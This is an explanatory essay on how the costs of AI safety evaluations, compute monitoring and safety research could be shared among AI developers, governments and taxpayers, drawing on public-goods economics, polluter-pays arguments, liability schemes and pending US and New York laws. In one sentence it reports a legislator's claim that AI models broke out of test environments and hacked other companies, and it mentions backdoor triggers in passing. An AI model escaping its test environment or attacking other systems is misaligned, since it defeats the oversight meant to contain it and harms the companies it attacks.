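# Sharing the cost of AI safety infrastructure among AI companies and governments

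## What has to be paid for, and who pays now

Shared AI safety infrastructure consists of three services that find and limit the dangers of advanced AI, and whose results benefit others besides the party that paid for them. Model evaluations test what an AI model can do and how it behaves, for example whether it can help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a company's network. Compute monitoring means checking who holds large numbers of AI chips and what they use them for ("compute" means the computing power that trains and runs AI models). Safety research looks for ways to make models more reliable and easier to control.

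Frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models, create most of the need for these services. The cost is hard to divide because the risks extend far beyond their customers. Their executives can argue that taxpayers should fund the services because they protect the whole public. Taxpayers can answer that the companies built the models that need testing. A finance minister in a country with no AI industry can point out that her country neither builds the models nor earns much from them, but a disaster would still affect it.

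### What drives the cost of each service

Most of the work in an evaluation comes before the model is tested. Specialists decide which dangerous ability to measure, write the tasks, build a realistic setting for them and work out how to score the answers. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimated the cost of this work for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body. Staff account for most of the estimate. Each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, based on a salary of $195,200 multiplied by roughly 1.8 to cover benefits and overheads. Outside contractors add 10 percent to the staff bill, and compute adds only 8 percent, or about $5.7 million of the full estimate of $84 million a year.

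Running the tests takes labour too. A model's performance depends heavily on the software tools around it, so testers have to try many set-ups before they can claim to have measured its best performance. They also read through hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to check whether it solved a problem properly, found the answer by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. This work recurs with every new model, whereas the Institute for Progress expects a finished suite of tests to last many years before it needs a major update. That looks optimistic for tests of ability, since testers learn little from a test that every new model passes, but tests still need to be rebuilt less often than they need to be run.

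The division between building tests and running them matters when charging developers. If building the tests costs F and running them on each model costs v, testing n models costs F + vn, and the average cost per model, F/n + v, falls as n rises. The Institute for Progress puts the cost of developing evaluations and standards at $24.6 million a year, and the cost of monitoring the field and running evaluations at $13.7 million. If the first sum is fixed and the second wholly variable, a centre that charged each developer only for the extra work its own models caused would recover 36 percent of the total. Counting the entire compute budget as variable raises the share to 44 percent, which still leaves more than half the cost unrecovered because no particular model caused it.

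Testing a model from a new developer costs somewhat more than testing a new model from a familiar one, because the testers must negotiate access and agree on how to protect trade secrets. Secure access can also be very expensive. Some tests require the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which a thief with enough hardware could copy and run. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged CAISI with a facility cut off from outside networks and able to withstand attacks by foreign states. It estimates that the center would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. The Institute for Progress estimate includes no construction costs, so the two budgets describe rather different institutions.

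The chips are a small part of such a facility. The Federation of American Scientists memo suggests that 128 to 512 top-end processors would be enough. Meta used 16,000 to train its Llama 3.1 405B model, and a cluster belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI has 200,000. Securing the facility is harder. According to the memo, neither existing data centres nor the AI companies are secure enough, and the builders would first have to do new security research. Nearly all of this cost is fixed, so the same facility could serve one developer or six for about the same money.

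The cost of compute monitoring depends mainly on the chips and data centres to be tracked, and hardly at all on the number of models. Inspectors read sales records, visit data centres and trace shipments. Devices that report a chip's location would have an upfront engineering cost and then a small cost per chip. A reseller that trains no models but moves chips through four countries can create more work for inspectors than a company that trains ten models in one data centre.

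In the United States, the closest thing to a budget for this work is that of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, reported that Congress gave the bureau $235 million for fiscal year 2026, a 25 percent increase, and pointed to reports that earlier underfunding had contributed to the smuggling of AI chips into China. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would raise the figure to $414.2 million. Both sums cover every technology the bureau controls, with no separate figure for AI chips, so they give only a loose upper limit on what it spends monitoring compute. They can't be used to estimate the cost of an international inspection system, which would have to cover chips outside American jurisdiction.

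The cost of safety research barely rises with the number of models or developers. The money goes to salaries and compute for experiments, and the total depends on how many open questions a funder wants to pursue. The British government's AI Security Institute runs a £5 million research fund that, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, awards up to £200,000 per project, enough for 25 grants at the maximum. Research spending has no obvious upper limit. For example, the Institute for Progress says that nobody yet knows how to test well for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and that a centre could hire many more researchers on the problem before the returns began to fall. Parties that share the cost of research therefore have to agree on the size of the budget as well as how to divide it.

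### Public goods and free-riding

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if the supplier can keep out those who don't pay. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues set out the four combinations. An oil reserve is rival and excludable, so it is a private good. A satellite network is excludable but not rival, so it is a club good. Fish in the open ocean are rival but not excludable, so they are a common good. A stable climate is neither rival nor excludable, which is what defines a public good.

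Published safety research closely fits the definition of a public good. Once a method for detecting deception in a model is published, a company that paid nothing can use it without taking anything away from the company that paid. Evaluations fit less well. The testers' time is rival, because a team that spends a month on one model can't spend the same month on another. The report is excludable as long as the testers show it only to the developer, and they can charge the developer directly.

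Officials decide whether a report stays excludable, and they can change that decision. CAISI used to publish findings on the models it tested, then stopped. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) announced a letter asking two White House officials to reverse this. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, noted that the centre still wasn't publishing by November. The tests cost the same whether or not the results are published, but publication lets rival companies, foreign governments and customers benefit as well as the developer and a few officials.

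Even when test results are secret, though, some of the benefit reaches other people. If testers find that a model will help plan an attack on a water system, and the developer fixes it before release, people who drink the water are safer even if they never learn of the test. The protection isn't excludable, even though the information is, so billing the developer may look natural but charges one party for something that benefits many. Whether that is unfair depends on who created the danger, a moral question that can't be settled by classifying goods.

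Free-riding means enjoying a shared good while leaving others to pay for it. For example, a test suite might cost $10 million to build and be worth $4 million to each of five developers. The suite is worth building because its total value is $20 million, but no company will spend $10 million alone to gain $4 million. If all five split the cost, each pays $2 million and comes out $2 million ahead. If one stays out and the other four pay $2.5 million each, the company that stayed out comes out $4 million ahead. Each company is therefore tempted to let the others pay, but if all five do so, the suite doesn't get built.

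The builder could admit only subscribers to the test suite. That solves the problem of payment but is somewhat wasteful, because serving one more user costs almost nothing and a company without access may release a less safe model. The company that refuses to pay may be the one that everybody else wants using the tests.

Blomquist and colleagues expect free-riding to leave AI safety underfunded, since companies bear the cost of precautions privately and can't capture all the benefit. They also describe an exception that the economist Mancur Olson called a privileged group, in which one member gains enough from a public good to provide it whatever the others do. If one developer in the example valued the suite at $12 million, it would build the suite alone and the other four would use it without paying. Large states may be in that position on AI safety. If they are, some infrastructure will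 exist without any cost-sharing agreement, though its owners will shape it around their own needs. Blomquist and colleagues also caution that calling safety a collective responsibility must not dilute the accountability of the developers and states with the most power over the outcome.

### Present budgets and payers

The United Kingdom has made the longest public funding commitment. DSIT (2025), the British science and technology ministry, planned £66 million for the AI Security Institute in 2025/26 and £240 million over the following four years, or £60 million a year. The ministry describes this as enough to maintain current operations. Because the yearly amount stays flat, inflation will reduce its real value, and it leaves no room to cover a growing number of models. British taxpayers pay for all of it, although American companies build most of the leading models.

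CAISI has far less money. Its appropriation for fiscal year 2026 is $10 million, out of $55 million for all AI work at its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to a letter to Congress from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies. The Institute for Progress puts the total at about $15 million a year by including a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. It thinks the centre needs $26 million for a bare-bones operation and $84 million to do everything the government has asked of it. ABC News put the $10 million at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. CAISI had recently been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and had no permanent leader.

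The White House's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would raise CAISI's funding to $27 million and pay for 34 new AI posts, while cutting the parent institute's budget by more than half, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). A House panel has advanced a bill that would put the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). None of this money is certain. The government is running on a stopgap measure that expires on 11 December 2026, and the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes funding levels for science agencies as still unsettled.

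Developers contribute access to their models. CAISI has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI that let it test models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Congress funds the testers, so taxpayers pay for a service that developers can use to find faults in their own products. Some US laws and bills would charge developers directly.

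In the European Union, access to models no longer depends on companies volunteering it. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit using these powers had 36 staff just before they took effect. The Commission's own count was slightly higher. Its reply to the European Parliament, quoted in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández), gave over 40 people for the safety unit and more than 140 for the whole office. Forkast, a trade publication, has since reported 40 new hires. The policy group Pour Demain thinks supervising general-purpose models alone will need at least 160 staff by 2030 and has doubts about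 the budget, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

At the American rate of $350,000 per person, 36 people would cost about $12.6 million a year. This gives only the order of magnitude of the budget, because European pay differs and the estimate leaves out compute and contractors.

Private evaluators, such as the American nonprofit METR, do similar work, and who pays them affects how much outsiders can trust their findings. Some companies and charities also pay into joint research funds.

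Developers' own safety spending is the hardest part of the total to count. A company's internal testers may protect millions of users, but their work counts as shared infrastructure only when the company shares the methods or results. Safety spending is also hard to define. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety measures also make models more capable, and others need capable models to work. Training a model to follow instructions reliably can be described as either safety work or product development, so two companies doing identical work could report very different totals. A developer that wants credit for such spending against its share of a common bill would have to show what it bought and who else can use it.

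The public budgets are tiny compared with the industry's finances. The British institute's £60 million is around $80 million. Adding CAISI's $15 million and the rough estimate for the European unit brings the total to under $110 million a year. Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind, reported revenue of about $350 billion and capital spending of about $52 billion for 2024. The three public budgets equal less than three hours of that revenue, or about 0.2% of the capital spending. The largest developers could afford the present bill many times over. That doesn't show that they owe it, and an equal split would burden a small developer much more than Alphabet.

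### Three principles, and three separate questions

The responsibility principle divides costs in proportion to the risk each party creates, the benefit principle in proportion to what each party gains from the service, and the ability-to-pay principle in proportion to each party's means.

A working scheme has to answer three questions: who pays (developers, chip makers, customers, taxpayers or some mixture), how to measure each payer's share, and who decides the total, the formula and what the money buys. Answering one leaves the others open, though people often argue about cost-sharing principles as if choosing one settled the matter.

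The principle that frontier developers should pay leaves open how to divide the bill among them. If one of two developers uses twice as much training compute as the other but earns half as much, it would pay two-thirds of the bill under a charge proportional to compute and one-third under a charge proportional to revenue. Each company therefore has a strong reason to argue for the formula that charges it less.

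Who makes the decisions can matter as much as the formula for sharing costs. American taxpayers fund CAISI whether it receives $10 million, $27 million or $84 million, but Congress and the White House choose the amount. Officials also chose to stop publishing the results, which changed what taxpayers got for the same money.

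## The case that those who create the risk should pay

Parents all over the world teach their children to clean up their own mess. In 1999 the philosopher Henry Shue used that rule to argue that industrial countries should bear most of the cost of climate change. He gave two reasons for the rule. Whoever makes a mess usually gains something by making it, so if others clean up, they bear the cost of someone else's gain. A person who doesn't have to clean up also has no reason to make a smaller mess next time. Shue concluded that a party that has gained by imposing costs on others without their consent should take on extra burdens in future, at least as large as the advantage it took.

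The argument applies fairly directly to frontier developers. A company that trains a model that could help someone build a weapon keeps the revenue, but the people the weapon would kill never agreed to the risk. If the company had not trained the model, nobody would have to pay testers to look for that ability.

But greenhouse gases have already done damage, while the AI catastrophes that legislators worry about haven't happened, so the principle has to cover risk as well as harm. A zoo pays for the fence around its tigers even if no tiger has ever got out. When the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted a polluter-pays principle in 1972, it applied the principle to the cost of preventing pollution before anyone extended it to compensation for victims. Model evaluations are the same kind of prevention cost.

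The philosopher Simon Caney pointed out in 2005 that "the polluter pays" can mean that each polluter pays for the harm its own acts cause, or that all polluters together pay for the total in proportion to what each contributed. The individual reading fits damages after an accident that investigators trace to one model, while the collective reading fits the cost of a shared test suite. Caney also found gaps in the principle, since many past emitters are dead, many didn't know that emissions did harm, and some were too poor to pay. He thought that people with the means to pay would have to cover the remaining cost.

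Those gaps are narrower in AI, because the companies still exist and can hardly plead ignorance. Friedman (2025) notes in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at between 10 and 25 percent and has publicly urged governments to treat the risk of extinction as a global priority. Even real ignorance wouldn't necessarily excuse the companies from paying. Shue separated responsibility from punishment, arguing that someone who couldn't foresee the damage doesn't deserve a penalty but may still be responsible for repairing it.

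Causation is a harder problem. If a criminal uses a model to make a weapon, the criminal is plainly responsible, and so perhaps is a company that built a product on the model and left out the safeguards. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, lets a large developer argue that somebody else caused an alleged harm, yet it charges only developers. Companies that only use, host or build on other firms' models are not frontier developers under the act, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The best defence of charging developers alone is that one fix before release protects against every later user. This argument depends on who can prevent harm most cheaply, so it holds even if the developer is less to blame than the criminal.

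### The price of a risk and the cost of a regulator

The economic argument doesn't depend on blame. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), Arthur Pigou discussed railway engines whose sparks set fire to woods beside the track. The railway doesn't count the burnt trees among its costs, so it runs more trains and takes fewer precautions than it would if it owned the woods. Pigou's remedy was a tax equal to the harm that falls on outsiders. For an uncertain harm, the equivalent tax is the probability of the harm multiplied by the damage it would cause.

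Suppose a developer's models carry a 0.1 percent chance each year of a $100 billion disaster, with all the harm falling on outsiders. The Pigouvian charge would be $100 million a year. If a precaution costing $30 million a year cut the chance to 0.02 percent, the charge would fall to $20 million a year. The company would take the precaution because spending $30 million would save it $80 million in charges.

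By contrast, a fee that only recovers the regulator's costs gives developers no direct incentive to be careful. If six developers split the $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress thinks CAISI needs for all its tasks, each pays $14 million. A developer that spends $30 million on the precaution still pays the same $14 million. The fee does pay for testers, whose findings may push the company to be more careful. But the fee itself can move in the wrong direction, since it rises when the regulator does more work and stays the same when a model becomes more dangerous.

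The Pigouvian charges also needn't match the regulator's budget. If all six developers carried the same risk, the charges would raise $600 million, about seven times the $84 million budget. The government needn't spend the money on AI safety, because the charge works by changing what is profitable for the company. Separately, for the budget to be worthwhile, the regulator would have to cut the $600 million of expected harm by at least 14 percent.

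Legislators have a good excuse for preferring the fee, because an accountant can audit a regulator's payroll, while nobody knows the probability of a disaster (p) or the damage it would do (D). Friedman cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert gave a 5 percent chance of an extinction-level event, and a tenth of them gave 25 percent or more. Those are guesses about the whole technology, and no one has a defensible way to turn them into a yearly figure for one company. Estimates of damage vary just as widely. Friedman's benchmarks are Hurricane Katrina, at $125 billion, and the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States, at $16 trillion. With the probability fixed at 0.1 percent, a Katrina-sized disaster implies a charge of $125 million a year and a pandemic-sized one a charge of $16 billion.

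### Why lawsuits are not enough

Liability seems to avoid the need for the government to estimate the risk each company creates. If a company must pay for whatever harm it causes, its expected payment is the probability of harm, p, multiplied by the damage, D. The company has to estimate p and D itself, and the government only has to run the courts.

In 1984, the legal economist Steven Shavell described when liability works better than safety regulation. Liability works well when companies know more about their risks than regulators do, and it costs less to administer because courts act only after someone is hurt. Regulation works better when a company couldn't pay for the harm it might cause, or when victims are unlikely to sue successfully. Shavell thought many risks call for both, and frontier AI is one of them. Developers know far more about their models than officials do, but the worst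 harms would cost more than developers could pay, and victims of a novel virus might never prove which model had helped design it. Public evaluations also strengthen the case for regulation, because they give regulators some of the knowledge they would otherwise lack.

Lawyers call a party that can't pay what it owes "judgment-proof". If the developer in the example is worth $20 billion, it can lose no more than that, however large the disaster. The precaution would cut the developer's expected loss from $20 million a year to $4 million. It would be spending $30 million to save $16 million, so it declines, even though the precaution would reduce total expected harm by $80 million a year. If the disaster happens, the victims go uncompensated for the other $80 billion.

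A charge on the part of the damage that the company can't pay for would close the gap. If the company can pay at most W, the charge would be p(D − W), which is $80 million a year before the precaution and $16 million after it. But setting the charge would again require estimates of p and D.

### Making developers answer for each other

Friedman proposes that if one frontier developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all of it, the others should be required to cover the rest, each in proportion to its riskiness. He bases this mainly on state insurance guaranty associations, through which solvent insurers pay the policyholders of failed ones. His example for setting each developer's share is the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which charges American banks according to formulas that combine measures of size and risk.

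In the running example, the five other developers would share the remaining $80 billion, or $16 billion each. The precaution would now save each of them an expected $12.8 million a year. Including the $16 million that the risky company saves, the industry gains the full $80 million a year. But the risky company still loses at most $20 billion, so the precaution still costs it $14 million more than it saves. The scheme makes it more careful only if its rivals pressure it or help pay. No single rival gains enough to cover the $14 million shortfall, but any two together do. The proposal therefore replaces a problem between a company and the public with a smaller free-rider problem among five competitors, which is probably easier to solve.

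Friedman expects rival AI companies to solve the problem by agreeing on safety practices and audits, sharing tools that make models safer, and setting up mutual insurers like the ones big American law firms run. He would add an antitrust exemption if needed. But incumbents with the power to judge newcomers' safety could use that power to keep them out, so an exemption would need limits.

He gives more attention to moral hazard, the tendency to take bigger risks when others will share the loss. His simplest solution is for the others to pay nothing until the responsible company has exhausted its own resources. He hesitates to apply this strictly, because a bankrupt developer's staff and models might end up with someone less scrupulous. As alternatives, he suggests a fixed trigger or treating the others' payments as loans to the responsible company.

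The American nuclear industry has applied a version of this idea for decades. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended in 1975, an operator first buys private insurance, now $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more than that, the operator of every large reactor in the country owes a retrospective premium of up to about $166 million per reactor per accident, paid in instalments of roughly $25 million a year. With some 95 reactors, the two layers provide about $16 billion. Operators have never had to pay the second layer. Claims from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island came to about $71 million, well within the first layer.

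The nuclear scheme departs from Friedman's in ways that matter. Each reactor owes the same amount, however well its operator runs it. The act also caps the total, and above the cap Congress decides what to do, so the public carries the extreme risk and the industry gets an implicit subsidy. The pool is much bigger, too. Six AI developers paying $166 million each would raise about $1 billion, which is why their shares would have to run to billions apiece, and a disaster bad enough to trigger payment would probably sink the value of all six at once. (Oil-spill funds also collect from a whole industry, but from the companies that receive the oil.)

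There is some evidence that nuclear operators police one another. Within a year of the Three Mile Island accident, US operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, and the political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about it *Hostages of Each Other*. It's hard to credit the retrospective premiums for this, since operators also feared that another accident would end their industry.

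Shared liability wouldn't fund evaluations directly, because developers would pay only after a disaster, but it would give them a reason to fund shared tests themselves. Friedman also concedes that shared liability depends on ordinary liability law, because if courts rarely hold developers liable, their rivals have little to fear.

### What American law charges developers

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the clearest charge on developers of any current law. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, must file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the cost of administering the act. The act's only instruction on dividing the cost is that the state's Department of Financial Services shall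 assess these developers "in pro rata shares" to cover its direct and indirect operating expenses.

The New York State Senate text of the RAISE Act gives no basis for calculating developers' pro rata shares. Equal shares, or shares based on revenue or training compute, would all seem to fit the wording but would produce very different charges. The department can write rules to implement the act, yet it doesn't appear to have published one on shares. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that the department's new technology office had already opened registration. In its findings, the legislature urged developers to take care in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but it wrote nothing comparable into the payment clause.

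The charge also funds a fairly limited set of tasks. The new office will collect incident reports, receive summaries of developers' own risk assessments and publish an annual report, but the act doesn't direct it to test models. A developer that refuses to pay owes the unpaid charge, while the separate penalty of $1,000 a day applies to missing or false disclosures. The law also forbids a developer that hasn't paid from operating in New York, which is presumably the main incentive to pay.

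The fees proposed in Congress shrank over the summer. The June 2026 draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have written CAISI into law and authorised $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029. It would also have authorised additional fees on large frontier developers and on independent verification organisations (IVOs), licensed outside bodies that check whether a developer meets safety requirements. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* gives no ceiling or formula for the fees. The authorised sum is ten times CAISI's present appropriation and more than the Institute for Progress estimate of its full needs, so taxpayers would have funded the base budget and developers anything beyond it. Congress would still have had to appropriate the money each year.

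Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a successor bill in July, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security charge large frontier developers fees "sufficient to offset the expenses of administering this subsection". That subsection sets up a register of developers. Two officials could probably run it. At the Institute for Progress's rate of $350,000 per official, six developers would each pay about $117,000, a little over a thousandth of the Pigouvian charge in the example. The fee would not cover writing the safety rules, licensing IVOs or reading incident reports, and the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* mentions no authorisation of money for these tasks.

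The July bill's requirements for outside checks would cost developers much more. Each large developer would have to hire an outside auditor every year, and the very largest would also have to retain an IVO, which would report at least every six months. Each developer would therefore pay for its own checks, as the responsibility principle recommends. The requirements do less to cover the shared cost of inventing the tests. IVOs would have to recover that cost through their prices or wait for a public body to invent the tests.

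The July bill would also have stopped states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting obligations on developers. Trahan's office named RAISE among the laws the bill targeted, and New York's assessment would have had little left to fund. That threat has receded. The current proposals are Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

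It is less clear who would pay under these newer texts. Hashim and colleagues compare the regulators' powers in detail but do not mention a charge on developers. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise civil penalties and emergency powers but do not mention fees either. Who pays matters most for SAFE, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while MONITOR and FRONTIER would leave the testing to IVOs. SAFE would, however, make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which is the kind of liability rule Friedman's scheme requires.

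Penalties can't replace a fee. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the July FRONTIER Act would allow $1 million per violation per day. Companies pay such fines only when they break the rules, so they would pay nothing for the risks they create lawfully. A regulator funded by fines would also run out of money when companies complied.

### Measuring a developer's share of the risk

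Legislators already use training compute to decide whom to regulate, and New York and the July bill both set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and an inspector can check it against chips and electricity. But compute becomes a less accurate measure of danger as training methods improve. If better methods halve the compute needed each year, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today will take 5 × 10²⁵ in two years and fall below the threshold, despite being just as capable. The July bill would let the Under Secretary raise the threshold but never lower it. Both texts also count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the main training run, so under a charge per operation, a developer that used extra compute to make its model refuse dangerous requests would pay more.

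Measuring development spending identifies companies that measures of compute and revenue miss. A laboratory that has spent $3 billion over three years and earned $100 million in each of them would be a large developer under the July bill, which sets thresholds of $1 billion in AI development spending and more than $50 million in revenue over 36 months. It would not be a large developer in New York, where only revenue above $500 million a year counts, so it would pay no share there. Revenue thresholds like these measure ability to pay at least as much as risk. But the July bill counts money spent on security and evaluation as development spending. This does little harm when the figure only sorts developers into tiers, but a charge proportional to that figure would tax the precautions it is supposed to encourage.

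Tested capability is a closer measure of the danger than compute. A developer whose model can guide a novice through making a pathogen would pay more than one whose model can't, however much compute each used. But testers need the developer's help to find a model's best performance, and a developer that pays more for a higher score has a reason to give them poor help. Risk also depends on safeguards, so a strong model with good ones may be safer than a weaker model that anyone can download and modify. A fair charge would have to rest on tests of the safeguards too, and testers would need to repeat them whenever the developer changed the product.

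That leaves the incident record, which insurers can use for drivers because drivers have plenty of accidents. But a developer with a 0.1 percent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe has a 99 percent chance of ten clean years. One that is ten times as dangerous still has a 90 percent chance, so ten years of records would hardly distinguish them. Smaller incidents are more informative, and some have now occurred. Jacobs, announcing the SAFE AI Act, pointed to models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies. But developers discover many of these incidents themselves, and charging for each one they report would give them a reason to hide incidents. It would be better to charge heavily for incidents that a developer hid and lightly, if at all, for those it reported promptly.

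Friedman suggests a formula that combines compute, parameter count (the number of weights in a model) and revenue. All three mostly measure size, so a developer could halve the risk it creates without changing its share of the cost. The bank insurer's method is more promising because it multiplies a base that reflects a bank's size by a rate that reflects its condition. An AI version could use compute as the base and set the rate by tests of safeguards, with a narrow range of rates at first because the tests are still crude.

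### Careful developers, absent developers and governments

Under a flat fee, a careful developer can fairly complain that it pays as much as a careless one. Price-Anderson has the same flaw. Rates that vary with safeguards would help, and so would charging each developer for the extra work its models cause, such as a second round of tests after it fails the first. But a careful developer should still contribute to the work of devising tests for dangerous abilities, because nobody can know which developers are careful before those tests exist. It has a much better case against paying extra for its rivals' failures, and the cost-recovery laws do not address this objection.

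Foreign and open-weight developers are also hard to charge. New York's law applies to any frontier model operating in the state, wherever the developer is based, but a state office can't easily collect from a company with no staff or assets in America. A developer that lets anyone download its model's weights for free may also fall below the revenue threshold and owe nothing. If six developers create equal risk, each should pay $14 million of the $84 million budget. If two of them can't be charged, either the other four pay $21 million each, which is 50% more than their own risk justifies, or the budget is $28 million short. The responsibility principle doesn't determine who should cover the shortfall, which was Caney's reason for including those able to pay.

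Fees of the present kind are too small to drive development abroad, despite occasional warnings from the companies that governments can charge. A developer in the July bill's top tier spends at least $10 billion over three years, so a fee of $14 million a year is at most about 0.4 percent of its annual spending. A Pigouvian charge for a pandemic-sized disaster would be $16 billion a year, nearly five times what a company at that $10 billion threshold spends annually. A country that imposed such a charge alone would probably lose the industry and keep much of the risk. Governments could collect some of the money in a way that foreign developers can't avoid, for instance through a charge on advanced chips, but buyers who use the chips for weather forecasts would then pay for a danger they didn't create.

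Governments also increase the risk by subsidising chip factories, buying military systems and urging their companies to beat foreign rivals. New York's act and the July FRONTIER Act both define catastrophic risk to exclude lawful activity by the federal government, the largest potential customer for dangerous abilities. On Caney's collective reading, the federal government should pay its share like any other contributor, which is a respectable argument for funding part of the work from taxes. The chemical weapons treaty sets a precedent by making countries that possess such weapons pay for inspecting them.

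However, what governments do doesn't excuse developers. Friedman quotes Elon Musk saying he stopped delaying work on humanoid robots and AI once he realised "it's happening whether I do it or not". Any coal plant owner could have said the same. If that excused one contributor, it would excuse them all, and the people exposed to the risk would have to pay.

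## The case that those who benefit should pay

People exposed to a risk benefit when somebody reduces it, and under an old theory of taxation they should pay for that benefit. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell set out the theory in 1896. He thought a parliament should always vote on a public service and the taxes to fund it together, and that the package should need nearly unanimous support. Everybody could in principle agree to fund a service that is worth more than it costs, because some division of the cost would leave them all better off. A service isn't worth funding if no such division exists.

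In 1919, the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl worked out how to divide the cost of a public good. People can buy different amounts of bread at the same price, but everyone gets the same amount of a public good, so the prices have to differ. He proposed that each party pay, for every unit, what the last unit is worth to that party.

Suppose a testing centre can build any number of test suites at $10 million each. The suites help developers find faults before their customers do, help businesses that buy AI services learn which models to trust, and help protect the public. The centre starts with the most worrying dangers, so each suite is worth less than the one before.

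| Value in $ million | Developers | Business customers | The public | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First suite | 6.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 20 |
| Fourth suite | 5 | 3 | 6 | 14 |
| Sixth suite | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Seventh suite | 3.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 8 |

The centre should stop at six suites, where the groups' combined value for the sixth suite equals its cost. In symbols, MB₁ + MB₂ + MB₃ = MC, where MB is each group's marginal benefit and MC is the marginal cost. The American economist Paul Samuelson gave the general version of this condition in 1954. Each group's Lindahl price is its value in the row for the sixth suite. Developers pay $4 million per suite, customers $2 million and the public $4 million, or $24 million, $12 million and $24 million for all six. At those prices, each group would choose six suites if it could set the number itself.

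But only the developers know what the suites are worth to them, and they have good reason to understate it. If they understate the value of every suite by $4 million, the centre builds four, and the developers' price falls to $1 million per suite. They get four suites for $4 million instead of six for $24 million, which leaves them $11.5 million better off. Customers and the public lose $13.5 million between them, because they pay more per suite and get fewer. If all three groups understate what the suites are worth to them, the centre may build nothing. In the 1970s economists designed payment rules under which each party does best by reporting honestly, but the payments generally don't add up to the cost.

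Governments that want to charge by benefit look for something measurable that rises roughly with it, such as tonnes of oil or hours of computing.

### User charges and general taxes

The principle supports a user charge where officials can identify who benefits. A developer that asks for a confidential test of its model can pay for the testers' time, much as drug makers pay fees towards the review of their products. A hospital that wants to know which of three models reads scans most reliably can pay for the comparison.

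Where a service protects everyone, the benefit principle supports general taxation. Testers can't withhold the protection from people who never use AI, and billing each person separately would make little sense when the $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress thinks CAISI needs comes to about 25 cents per American. An income tax would collect more of that from the rich. Lindahl's theory can partly justify this, since richer people are usually willing to pay more for the same reduction in danger. However, Wicksell warned that the benefit principle gives just results only if the existing distribution of income is just.

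Taxpayer funding also makes the public the testers' client. A developer that commissions a test wants to know quickly whether it can release its model, while the public wants to know what harm the model could do if misused, including harm the developer would rather not discover. Publicly funded testers can look for dangers that no customer has asked about. They can test foreign models that anyone can download, even though the makers would never hire them. They can also give the finished test suite, at almost no extra cost, to small laboratories that couldn't afford a fee.

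The public is only loosely a client, though. Officials instruct the testers, and taxpayers haven't been able to see what they paid for since CAISI stopped publishing its findings. This argument for taxpayer funding is much stronger where the law also requires testers to publish their findings, except for details that would help an attacker.

The obvious objection to public funding is that taxpayers would be subsidising some of the richest companies in the world. When taxpayers cover part of the cost of selling a model safely, the developer can charge less than the full cost, which gives it an unearned advantage over products that don't need safety testing. A subsidy of $84 million a year is too small to distort the market much, but it is also small enough that the companies could easily pay it themselves.

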